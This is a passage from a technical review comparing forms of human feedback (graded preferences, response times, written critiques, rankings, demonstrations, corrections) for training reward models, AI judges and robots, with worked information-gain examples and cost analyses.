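In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reward models were more accurate when the labels had five levels than when they had three, and more accurate with three than with two. One condition used the exact share of people who prefer each reply, which no annotator knows, so the labels presumably came from a simulation.

### Strength without asking for it

A system may be able to infer the strength of a preference from data it already has. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, and they agree more often when the difference is clear. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses either signal to rank comparisons by strength of preference. If an annotator decides three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the method trains the reward model to score the preferred response higher in all three, with the largest gap in the first and the smallest in the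 third. It uses only the order of the times, and it compares them only within one annotator's work because some people are faster than others.

With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a real dataset in which four people judged each pair of replies and said whether their preference was slight or clear. They repeated each experiment 30 times and measured accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

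| Signal of strength | Result compared with plain choices |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four people | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 0.6 points higher, which could be chance |
| Response time | No benefit |

The recorded times may have been useless because they included answering other questions about the replies. Stated strength had only two levels, and one was more common than the other, so there were fewer comparisons to put in order. Even so, this result is a reason to be cautious about the large gain from seven levels on HelpSteer2, which comes from a single pair of reward models.

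Training with agreement as the signal matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement requires several judgements per pair. Four people judging 70 pairs give 280 judgements, and a developer could instead buy one judgement on each of 280 different pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues did not compare these options.

Developers can also use strength labels to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, added margins to DPO based on the strength of each preference. In two tests on HelpSteer3 prompts, a reward model rated their language model's replies higher than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO 68% and 65% of the time. Their method also adjusts for the length of replies and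 for how uncertain preferences are on each prompt, so the strength labels may account for only part of the gain.

### Written critiques

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models or judges, are language models that write a comparison of two replies before choosing the better one. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct verdicts. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can often reach the correct one through bad reasoning, which training then reinforces.

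Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often AI judges reach a correct verdict but give a flawed critique. They compared the judges' critiques with critiques people had written for the same replies in HelpSteer3. A flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of a small specialised judge's. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with the person's, so some of these critiques may have given different but valid reasons.

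Their training method gives a judge model a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, with a bonus if its main arguments also match the person's. GPT-5 mini, another language model, compares the arguments. On 49 critiques, its comparisons matched hand-made labels 42 times. When the researchers instead asked it directly whether each critique was correct, it matched the labels only 24 times, so the human critiques seem to have supplied information it lacked.

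Most comparisons in the training data had no human critique, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus for those comparisons. They tested the bonus by training a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without it on the same 164,000 comparisons. Without the bonus, the judge's accuracy averaged 61.6% across seven benchmarks. They report an average of 64.8% with the bonus, but the seven scores listed in the paper average 63.4%, so the gain was about 1.9 points.

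They also used each judge to train a language model. Four other language models then compared the two, and the model trained with the critique-based judge won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to preserve more of what a critique contains. A helper model lists the key points that a good critique of the two replies should cover, and a checking model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the critique scores

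2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A critique that matches two key points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7. This score adds to the reward for a correct verdict. If all the judge's attempts at a comparison fail, the system prompts the judge to revise one of them using the key points that attempt missed or got wrong.

The training data were 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges based on two language models.

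| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.41% | 65.20% |
| Rewarding correct verdicts | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Verdicts and Wang and colleagues' bonus | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| Verdicts and key points (EnGRICH) | 69.22% | 70.32% |

The critiques added about 3 points with EnGRICH and almost nothing with Wang and colleagues' bonus. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the difference between the two methods could be smaller than it looks. But the table shows that a critique's value depends heavily on how the system uses it. Merely imitating the critiques was worse than rewarding correct verdicts.

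Both teams also found that human critiques helped only when they influenced training on the comparisons without critiques too. When Li and colleagues used key points only on the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, the Gemma judge's average fell to 67.4%, the same as with verdicts alone. When Wang and colleagues gave the bonus only on comparisons with human critiques, the results were worse than with verdicts alone. They suggest that rewarding some comparisons differently from others disrupts the judge's training.

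Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 comparisons and their labels. Accuracy rose as they added critiques, and even the smaller numbers helped. This is good evidence that adding critiques to a fixed set of labels is useful. But part of the gain may have come from Qwen3.7-Max, the large language model that converted the human critiques into the key points used to train the helper, because adding critiques also added more of that model's output to the training.

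### Short reasons or long rubrics?

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared short critiques with rubrics, which list the criteria for a good reply. The critiques were the one or two sentences that annotators had written to explain their choices in HelpSteer3. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a rubric for each comparison. The rubrics were about 7.7 times as long as the critiques.

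The training method runs the same judge with and without the written feedback, then moves the word probabilities of the judge without feedback towards those of the judge with it. In one example, the judge had an 83% probability of naming originality as a criterion for a story. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and when the judge was given that reason, it put more probability on alternatives such as correctness. Words that named or defined criteria made up 17% of the judges' text but 44% of the difference in probabilities that training tried to remove. Reasons therefore seem to teach a judge largely what to look for.

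The best version of the method ignores the 70% of words where the feedback did most to make the judge more certain, so that the judge doesn't memorise particular phrases. Its results for a judge based on Qwen3-4B were:

| Feedback | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 81.92% | 70.35% | 76.14% |
| Long rubric from a model | 84.61% | 70.69% | 77.65% |
| Short reason from a person | 84.72% | 73.36% | 79.04% |

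The short reasons were better overall, but almost all of their advantage over rubrics came from one benchmark. Hong and colleagues suggest that the reasons did better because a reason explains one person's actual choice, while a rubric can include criteria that had no influence on it. The comparison doesn't show that brevity helps, because the two kinds of feedback also differed in author and content, and the judge's instructions differed slightly. To isolate the effect of length, the same people would have to write both forms.

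The gain over "correct verdict only" is also uncertain, because that judge was trained by a different method. Training a judge by the feedback method, but with only the correct verdict as feedback, would show how much the wording of the reasons contributes. The training method clearly matters, since reasons gave a larger, 30-billion-parameter judge no overall gain when training used every word (80.17% against 80.31%), but a gain of about 2 points when training ignored 70% of the words.

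For that larger judge, the benefit depended on the kind of question. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 80.5% on chat and from 71.8% to 79.2% on comparisons that tested whether the judge put facts ahead of persuasive writing. On the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, it fell from 87.4% to 84.2%. A person's reason is most useful when answers could be judged by several criteria. In mathematics the criterion is obvious, and the hard part is checking the answer.

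### Better form, or just more feedback?

None of these studies gave annotators equal time for each form. The table shows who supplied the feedback in each comparison.

| Study | Forms compared | Same source for both? | Who gave the richer form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Slocum | Choice, amount a person would pay | Yes | People |
| Liu and colleagues | Two, three or five levels | Yes | Probably a simulation |
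| Afsharrad and colleagues | Choice, seven levels | Yes | People |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Choice, stated strength, agreement, speed | Yes | People |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Choice, graded preference | Yes | People |
| Wang and colleagues | Label, label with critique | Yes, where critiques exist | People, with a model predicting the bonus elsewhere |
| Li and colleagues | Label, label with critique | Yes, where critiques exist | People, with models extracting and extending key points |
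| Hong and colleagues | Label, label with short reason | Yes | People |
| Hong and colleagues | Short reason, long rubric | No | A person wrote the reason and a model the rubric |

Using the same source for both forms avoids confusing a better form with better annotators. But in most of these studies, researchers collected the richer answer and then discarded part of it to create the plain one. The richer condition therefore always had more information, and the time annotators would have saved by giving only plain answers was never used to collect more of them. The results show that preference strength and reasons are often worth using once a project has them, but not that collecting them is better than collecting more choices. In a closer test of that question, using cancer pathology reports, additional labelled reports improved accuracy more than highlights did.

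*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) derived two kinds of rating from the same judge, neither of which used the other's information. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 and also described what the reply lacked. The researchers turned each description into a second score by measuring how similar its wording was to the reply's. The 1-to-10 scores tied on 43% of pairs, and the similarity scores tied on 2%. Fewer ties leave more pairs to train on, but random scores would also produce few ties, so the tie rates are weak evidence of which form is more accurate. Stranges and Yang leave tests with human judges to future work.

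The case for changing the form of feedback is strongest for graded preferences, because they seem to take little extra time. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators estimated that naming an amount took them only 6% to 10% longer, so a modest improvement would justify it. Critiques need to bring a larger benefit to justify the time spent writing them, and they are most likely to do so when annotators could reasonably judge replies by different criteria. Critiques on a fifth of the comparisons were enough for a gain of about 3 points, so a developer could ask for them on only some comparisons and for plain choices on the rest.

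## How long does each form take, and does that change which is best?

An annotator who spends a minute writing a critique could have spent it making several more choices between replies. A fair comparison of query forms therefore has to account for both the information each answer adds and the time it takes.

### Information per second

The information rate of a query is its expected information gain *I* divided by the expected cost of the answer:

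*R* = *I* / E[cost].

The information in an answer can be compared with the money or effort it takes, but it is usually compared with the time, which gives a rate in bits per second. A yes or no from the doctor who is right on 99% of the easier images and 81% of the harder ones gives 0.53 bits. If the doctor also says whether the image is an easier or a harder one, the answer gives 0.61 bits. That is 15% more, so the fuller answer has the higher rate only if it takes less than 15% longer. This leaves about 9 seconds for the addition if the doctor studies the image for a minute, and about half a second if the doctor answers in four seconds.

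Richer answers therefore add relatively little time when people spend most of their time examining the case. This may partly explain why naming an amount of money added little time for people who had already read two replies from a language model, while stating doubts about a small photograph took many times longer than labelling it.

### Labelling, selecting and ranking words

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of teaching a model to tell positive words from negative ones. A person can label a single word, or select the most positive or most negative word from a set and label that one. They can also rank the whole set and mark where the positive words end, which labels every word in it.

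The model represents each word as a list of 300 numbers and looks for a boundary that separates positive words from negative ones. Words further from the boundary tend to have stronger sentiment scores, so the researchers assume that a person's impression of word *i* is

score<sub>*i*</sub> = *a d*<sub>*i*</sub> + *b* + noise,

where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the word's distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the negative side. With the type of noise they chose, the probability that a person selects word *i* as the most positive is

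P(*i*) = e<sup>*k d*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*k d*<sub>*j*</sub></sup>.

The sum runs over the words in the set, and *k* is larger when people are more consistent. For two words, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model of ranking applies the same formula repeatedly, as the person picks the most positive word, then the most positive of those left, and so on. If *k d* is 2, 1, 0 and −1 for four words, a person selects the first word 64% of the time and ranks all four in the expected order 31% of the time.

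To count how many questions each form needs, the researchers simulated the annotator. They drew each word's score at random around its average in an existing dataset, then used the scores to determine the answer. For each question, the system chose words for which the boundaries that were still plausible predicted different answers.

The times came from real people. The researchers recruited 101 crowd workers, who each answered 20 selection and 20 ranking questions on sets of two to eight words, plus some questions with obvious answers as checks. Straight lines described the average times well, where *n* is the number of words:

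selection: 4.01 + 0.63*n* seconds

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41*n* seconds.

An extra word adds little time to a selection because the person only has to read it, while in a ranking they also have to place it. The table combines these times with the number of questions needed to reach 75% accuracy in simulation, using sets of four words for selection and ranking.

| Form | Maximum bits per answer | Questions needed | Seconds each | Total time |
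|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes |
| Selection with label | 3 | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Ranking with labels | 6.9 | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest questions, but selection takes the least time.

The paper lists about 4.3 bits for the ranking, but its own formula gives log₂ 120, or 6.9, because four words have 24 possible orders and the dividing line has five possible places. The corrected figure also fits the results better. Multiplying the maximum bits per answer by the number of questions gives 1,310 for labels, 1,404 for selections and 1,319 for rankings, so the number of questions was almost inversely proportional to the maximum bits per answer.

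Selection's lead over ranking is too small to rely on. Elsewhere in the paper, the same target requires about 500 selections or 196 rankings, which would take 54 and 57 minutes respectively. In the table, selection also needs 277 more questions than ranking, so a one-second wait for each question to load would make ranking faster.

Both forms have a much clearer lead over labels, although the 4.37 seconds for a label seems to be an estimate. The timed sets had at least two words, and 4.37 is the average of the two lines' predictions for a one-word set.

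The simulation probably makes ranking look better than it is. Quality checks removed 18 of the 101 people from the selection data and 38 from the ranking data, although the check questions had only two words, such as "happy" and "sad". Real people apparently make more mistakes with the ranking screen, which the simulated annotator never misused.

### How the saving reaches 57%

Sets of four are not the best choice for either form. To find the best combination of form and set size, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated each combination's information gain relative to a label, then divided it by the predicted response time. The relative gains stayed nearly constant as the model learned, so a few early estimates were enough.

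Selection gave the most information per minute when people chose from three words, although choosing from ten gave more per question. For ranking, the information per minute kept rising up to ten words, the largest set considered, so the method used rankings of ten. The paper reports that this cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels on actively chosen words. If that figure is for the same 75% target, learning took about 41 minutes instead of 95, or roughly 56 rankings at 44 seconds each.

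However, nobody timed a ranking of ten words. A curve in which time grows with the square of the set size fitted the ranking data almost as well as the straight line, and it predicts 52 seconds instead of 44. The saving would then be about 49%.

The information rate also predicts time imperfectly. The estimated rate was higher for ranking than for selection at every set size, yet selection with sets of four reached 75% accuracy slightly sooner. This may be chance, or some of the extra information from ranking may have made the model's boundary more precise while changing how it classified only a few words.

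The best form also depends on the interface and the annotators. Under a different set of assumed response times, selecting between two words gave the highest rate. Larger sets add less when annotators' answers are noisy. A project would need to time its own annotators before adopting ten-word rankings.

The researchers also tested the three forms on whether landscape photographs were attractive, using scores from an online photography community. Reaching 63% accuracy took 84% fewer rankings than labels. If people took as long to judge photographs as words, ranking would take about 37% less time than labeling, but the researchers timed only words.

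Choosing the form with the most bits per minute can also waste limited time. Suppose a doctor has ten minutes, and one form provides 6.6 bits in six minutes while another provides 5 bits in five. The first has the higher rate, but the doctor has time for only one question of that form, or for two of the second, which provide up to 10 bits. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of how people correct image-outlining models, likewise warns that choosing by gain divided by cost is not generally the best rule over many rounds.

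Another option is to subtract the cost instead of dividing by it. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a robot that scores each request as its information gain minus β times its cost, where β is a number the designers tune. Suppose one question provides 1 bit in 4 seconds and another provides 3 bits in 15 seconds. Dividing favours the short question, while subtracting favours the long one if β is 0.1 and the short one if β is 0.2. The designers therefore have to decide how many bits a second of someone's time is worth. The costs can be settings too, as in Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues' *INQUIRE* (2022), a method for robots that choose between kinds of question.

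### Rough labels or full outlines?

The time gap between forms is much wider in image segmentation, where a model has to assign every pixel to a class, such as "road" or "car". *Full or Weak annotations?* (Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues, 2023) cites figures of over 200 seconds to draw the outlines in a typical photograph by hand. Listing the classes that appear in the image is far quicker but doesn't show where they are. A model can learn general visual features from many such lists, then learn to place the boundaries from fewer outlines.

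Their method decides how to divide a fixed budget between the two. If a list costs 1 unit and an outlined image costs 12, a project can afford *C* lists and *S* outlined images as long as

*C* + 12*S* ≤ budget.

With 1,200 units, for example, it could buy 100 outlined images, or 50 outlined images and 600 lists.

The project first annotates a small share of the images in each way. It then trains many models on random subsets of these annotations, with different numbers of lists and outlines, and records how well each model does. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical method for predicting values between and beyond known points, estimates the score for combinations nobody has tried, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Its starting assumption is that the score grows like

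γ<sub>*c*</sub> log(β<sub>*c*</sub>*C* + 1) + γ<sub>*s*</sub> log(β<sub>*s*</sub>*S* + 1).

The method fits the γs and βs to the recorded scores. Because of the logarithms, each new annotation helps less than the last one of its kind, so the better kind to buy next can change during the project. The method buys annotations in eight rounds. In each round, it picks the cheapest batch expected to achieve a set share of the improvement still possible with the whole budget, then refits the Gaussian process with the new data.

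Gamazo Tejero and colleagues compared this with ten fixed splits, which spent between 50% and 95% of the budget on outlines. No fixed split was best on all four datasets. Spending 90% on outlines worked best for eye scans but poorly for underwater photographs. On everyday photographs, spending 95% on outlines was the best fixed split at the smallest budget and remained superior up to 12,000 units, but it was below average beyond 25,000. A large project that chose the best split from a small pilot would therefore have ended up with a below-average one.

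The adaptive method did well on average but was not always the best. It did worse on the underwater photographs once the budget passed 3,500 units, because scores there did not grow logarithmically.

Two choices in the experiment limit how well its results apply to real projects. First, it assumed how much longer an outline takes than a list. The paper cites an estimate of about 100 times as long, but the main tests used 12. The method also did reasonably well with ratios from 5 to 50. Second, and more importantly, the models started with random weights. Many projects start from a network already trained on a large collection of labelled images, and the researchers say that the lists would then add little and might even do harm.

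Scribbles are a compromise between lists and outlines, because a quick stroke across a car shows roughly where the car is. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) reports that scribbles taking 109 hours trained a model about as well as detailed outlines taking 4,463 hours. When each was limited to 109 hours, the model trained on scribbles did 18.5% better than the one trained on outlines. The paper describes 109 hours as 6% of the time for the full set of outlines, but it is about 2.4%. The hours are based on assumed times per annotation, so they don't include time that real annotators would lose to mistakes or breaks.

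### Fewer marks can take just as long

A person can also correct the model's outline instead of drawing one. Researchers often measure the effort by counting clicks or corrected objects, but Sporring shows why these counts can mislead. They leave out the time people spend looking for errors, which is much of the work. In a study by Benenson and colleagues, people could make up to four corrections in each of three rounds. They took about four seconds to decide that an outline needed no correction, and rounds with four clicks were faster than rounds with three. Later rounds took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find.

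Simulated people can make correction look even easier. Antonov and colleagues collected 475,544 real clicks and built a simulator that clicks where people do. Reaching the same quality took about 5% to 29% more clicks with this simulator than with a conventional one.

Studies that timed people found mixed results. One physician used RootPainter3D, a system that learns from corrections, to outline 933 hearts. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. The saving over the whole project was presumably smaller, because by the last ten the system had learned from all the earlier corrections.

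Matching the total time is a stricter test. With an earlier version, RootPainter, two annotators spent equal time correcting a model's outlines and drawing full ones. The resulting models' measurements had an R² of 0.80 with corrections and 0.75 with full outlines, where 1 is a perfect fit. The difference was well within the margin of error, and both annotators had co-written the study. Corrections may therefore save a lot of time on the current image without producing a better model for the same amount of annotation time.

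### Costs that seconds miss

Two questions that take equally long can differ in how tiring or annoying they are. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured several of these costs with 144 people. Half of them taught a simulated spacecraft to land, and half worked on captions for photographs. Everyone used four forms of feedback:

- demonstrating the landing or typing a caption
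- giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- choosing the better of two landings or captions
- marking the best part of a landing, or the part of a photograph that justified a caption.

Marking evidence was the slowest form in both tasks, and people rated it the most frustrating and mentally demanding. This adds to the case against asking for it on every image. However, the participants were crowd workers, and a radiologist may find it natural to point at a shadow on an X-ray.

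In the landing task, choosing between two videos took longer than demonstrating a landing or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people were less confident in their choices, although researchers often assume comparisons are easy. A comparison requires looking at two things, which adds more time for videos than for short captions. People in the landing task still preferred comparing to giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even though it was slower, and they liked demonstrating best. In the caption task, they preferred giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

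Physical demonstrations can be hard work. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who chose between simulated robot movements with 12 from an earlier study who had guided a robot's arm by hand. Ratings of physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that could be due to chance, and excluding physical demand shrank the gap from 6.8 points to 2.6. For the people choosing between movements, being told which feature the robot was unsure about made the questions easier and reduced the workload, even though the form of the answer stayed the same.

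There is less evidence about interruptions. Koppol and colleagues had participants press a key whenever a circle turned pink, so a slow reaction suggested that the main question was taking up their attention. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking photographs, the form they rated hardest. The researchers suggest this was because slower questions gave people more chances to respond to the circle. The test also doesn't measure how long a person takes to get back to the work a question interrupted.

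Even a short interruption per question would change which forms are faster. If each question about words also made a specialist lose one minute of concentration, reaching 75% accuracy would take about 23 hours with labels, 9 with selections and 4 with rankings. A system that interrupts people should therefore ask for more each time, or save up its questions and ask them together. But in active learning, saving up questions prevents the system from using one answer to choose the next question.

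Fatigue, however, is a reason for shorter sessions and simpler questions. Participants in the study that timed the word questions took about 20 minutes on average, including the instructions. One person teaching the model to 75% accuracy would need 50 minutes or more, and might slow down or become careless. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that questions from late in the model's training took no longer than early ones with the same number of words, but this tested whether the questions became harder, not whether people became tired. They acknowledge that their model of people's answers ignores fatigue.

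With specialists, availability can matter more than price. The word study's crowd workers earned about $12 an hour on average, and a project that needed more answers could hire more of them. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues point out that this isn't possible when only a few doctors can annotate the images. The best form is then the one that gives the most information per minute of the doctor's time, even if it needs more computing or more work from others. For example, a trained assistant could draw a first outline of a tumour and leave only the uncertain edge to the doctor.

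## How can a learner compare forms of question before asking?

To choose the form of question that yields the most information per minute, a system has to estimate how informative each answer will be before asking. It also needs a common way to describe very different answers, such as a yes, a push on a robot's arm or a sentence. Much of the work on this problem comes from robotics, where people can teach by showing, comparing, correcting or speaking.

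### Every answer as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A robot is trying to learn a person's reward function for its movements. Each option stands for one or more movements, so the robot can work out how good the option is under any candidate reward function.

| Form | The person's options | What an option stands for |
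|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two movements on show | That movement |
| Demonstration | Every movement the person could show | That movement |
| Correction | Every push the person could give | The planned movement, bent smoothly to include the push |
| Switching off | Off, or do nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the planned movement |
| Instruction | Every instruction that might apply | Any movement that obeys it |

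The person can see some of these sets, but others are only implied. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that the rest of its plan was worse than standing still.

The framework assumes that people usually choose good options but sometimes make mistakes. If *r* is the person's reward function, the probability that they choose option *c* is

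P(*c* | *r*) = e<sup>β*r*(*c*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*c′*</sub> e<sup>β*r*(*c′*)</sup>,

where the sum runs over all the options. β is the rationality coefficient. When it is zero the person chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they choose the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in scores multiplied by β. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for "good enough". If you know only how far someone's average choice falls short of the best, the formula gives the pattern of choices with the highest entropy, so it adds no other assumption about their mistakes.

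After each answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have given that answer. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. It can do this with a demonstration, then a correction, then a comparison, as long as the person's mistakes are independent.

The meaning of an answer depends on the options the person had. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can infer this only if it considers the other instructions the person could have given. It can also misread an answer if it is wrong about which options the person had. For example, if a person can't lift the robot's arm above shoulder height, their low demonstration isn't evidence that they dislike high movements.

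### Counting the bits in advance

By Bayes' rule, an answer *c* multiplies the probability of a reward function *r* by P(*c* | *r*) / P(*c*), where P(*c*) is the average probability of that answer over all the candidates. The expected information gain is the average logarithm of this factor:

*I* = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r*) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> P(*c* | *r*) log₂ [P(*c* | *r*) / P(*c*)].

This equals the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the robot knew the reward function. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

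Suppose a robot can take four routes to carry coffee across a room with a rug. It has two candidate reward functions, each with a probability of 50%. In one, the person wants to protect the rug, and in the other, they want their coffee quickly. The value of β is 1.

| Route | Reward if the rug matters | Reward if speed matters | Chance of demonstrating it if the rug matters | Chance if speed matters |
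|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 0 | 3 | 3% | 64% |
| Over the edge of the rug | 1 | 2 | 9% | 24% |
| Just clear of the rug | 2 | 1 | 24% | 9% |
| Well clear of the rug | 3 | 0 | 64% | 3% |

The robot could ask the person to compare the first route with the last. A person who cares about the rug picks the last route 95% of the time, and one who cares about speed picks the first 95% of the time. Either answer makes the robot 95% sure of one reward function. That leaves 0.28 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.72 bits.

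The robot could instead ask for a demonstration. There is a 68% chance the person shows the first or last route, which also leaves 0.28 bits of uncertainty. There is a 32% chance they show one of the middle routes, which makes the robot only 73% sure and leaves 0.84 bits. The average left is 0.46 bits, so the expected gain is 0.54 bits.

The comparison provides more information, even with only two possible answers instead of four, because it leaves out the middle routes. But a comparison between the two middle routes would provide only 0.16 bits, so a system has to find the best question within each form before it can compare the forms.

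*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) shows why a learner needs to model how the person will answer. A self-driving car is learning how fast its owner likes to merge, and any speed from 20 to 30 miles an hour is equally likely. If the car asks the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1, the expected information gain is close to zero, because the owner can't feel the difference and would answer almost at random. The gain would be a full bit only if the owner answered perfectly, since the question splits the range in half. Asking the owner to choose between 22 and 28 would be much more useful.

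### How INQUIRE chooses a form

INQUIRE, the method by Fitzgerald and colleagues, applies this calculation to demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no judgements of a single movement. It repeats five steps:

1. It samples possible movements from the robot's current position by choosing actions at random, and holds a sample of possible reward functions. Each reward function is a list of weights on features of the movement.
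2. It calculates e<sup>β*r*</sup> for every movement under every reward function. From these numbers it works out the probability of each answer to each possible question in all four forms.
3. It finds the question with the highest expected information gain within each form.
4. It divides each form's best gain by the logarithm of that form's cost, and asks the question with the highest result.
5. It refits the sampled reward functions to all the answers so far.

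Sharing the numbers in step 2 makes the search practical. A comparison uses the numbers for two movements, while a demonstration uses those for all the sampled movements. But the movements come from random actions, so the sample may not contain the one the person wants.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated tasks. When every form of question was treated as equally demanding to answer, INQUIRE usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons in three of the tasks: controlling a simple physical system, landing a spacecraft and arranging a pizza. In the landing task, it sometimes returned to demonstrations. The fourth task was to estimate eight weights directly, with no demonstrations available. INQUIRE asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions of that task and comparisons after that.

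In another test, a demonstration cost 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a yes-or-no question 5. INQUIRE then asked more yes-or-no questions. Because INQUIRE divides by the logarithm of the cost, the penalty for a demonstration was only about 1.86 times that for a yes-or-no question (log 20 / log 5), although a demonstration cost four times as much. If a demonstration would provide 1.2 bits of information and a yes-or-no question 0.5, the demonstration scores higher, but it would score lower if the bits were divided by the cost itself.

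The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If the costs were in seconds, the penalty for a demonstration would be 1.86 times the penalty for a yes-or-no question, but converting them to milliseconds would reduce that ratio to 1.16. A cost of 1 would make the rule divide by zero. Dividing by the cost itself, or subtracting a multiple of it, avoids both problems.

On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate reward functions than systems that used a single form of question or a system that always asked for three demonstrations and then comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position. A second demonstration from there would largely repeat the first, so always asking for three wastes questions.

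All the teachers in these tests were simulations that knew the true reward function and gave the best answer they could find. INQUIRE also used the same β for all four forms, but Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that real mistakes differ between forms. A person's imperfect demonstration may still be close to what they want, while a mistaken yes means the opposite of what they intended.

INQUIRE always asks something, even if no question would help much. *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, 2018) describes an earlier method that can choose not to ask. The robot in that study learned to recognise the objects needed to prepare a lunch, such as the fruit and the main dish. It could request an example of an object, a label for one it saw, or a list of the features that matter. For each question, the robot simulated the possible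 answers and retrained its classifiers on them. It asked only if the expected score was higher than its current one.

This helped when the scene changed slowly. Robots using the other strategies asked at every step, so they used up their 60 questions in 60 steps, often on objects they had already seen. The selective robot spread its questions over 374 steps, mostly asking soon after something had changed, and was significantly more accurate after 50 questions. However, one of the researchers answered all the questions, and the method did not account for the effort of answering. In the slow setting, 52% of the robot's questions were requests for examples, which take people more time. Bıyık and colleagues include effort in their stopping rule, so their robot stops asking when the effort of another answer outweighs its expected benefit.

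### Demonstrations first, comparisons later?

Several studies found the same order as INQUIRE. Jeon and colleagues simulated robots that had to cross grids of coloured squares and learn how much a person liked each colour. Demonstrations worked best at first, when the robots knew little, and comparisons worked best later. Using both gave better results than demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than comparisons alone.

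That experiment assumed perfect answers, and its scoring put comparisons at a disadvantage. It scored demonstrations by how many candidate reward functions would remain on average, but comparisons by how many would remain in the worst case. The learner might have switched to comparisons sooner if both had been scored the same way.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the order. It studies machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the right reward function chooses the feedback that will convey it best. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions and emergency stops ruled out the fewest. A demonstration implies that the chosen route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, while a comparison implies this for only one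 alternative.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward function further than demonstrations, corrections or stops. A person can compare any two routes, including routes with different starting points, while demonstrations show only the best route from each starting point and not how the person would rank two bad ones. The proof assumes an expert who never makes mistakes, and the five-answer test counts a demonstration as one answer however long it takes.

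But a question's content can matter more than its form. Larian and colleagues also tested grids containing lava, with the feedback chosen at random. Emergency stops worked better than comparisons there, because the simulated people stopped the robot just before it entered the lava. Two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons gave little information about it.

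The choice of environment can matter too. If a room has no rug, no question about routes through it can show whether the person minds the robot crossing rugs. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited feedback from one environment can be consistent with reward functions that disagree in other environments. Their method therefore chooses the environments first and then the questions within them. In tests on ordinary grids, the resulting reward functions led to perfect behaviour in ten new environments, while random choices with the same number of questions did much worse.

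Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks for comparisons. The robot doesn't tailor the demonstrations to what it already knows, so it loses little by collecting them early, and it can then choose comparisons that address what it still doesn't know. This result concerns only the order in which to collect the two forms and doesn't show that demonstrations are always worth requesting.

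### How reliable is the person?

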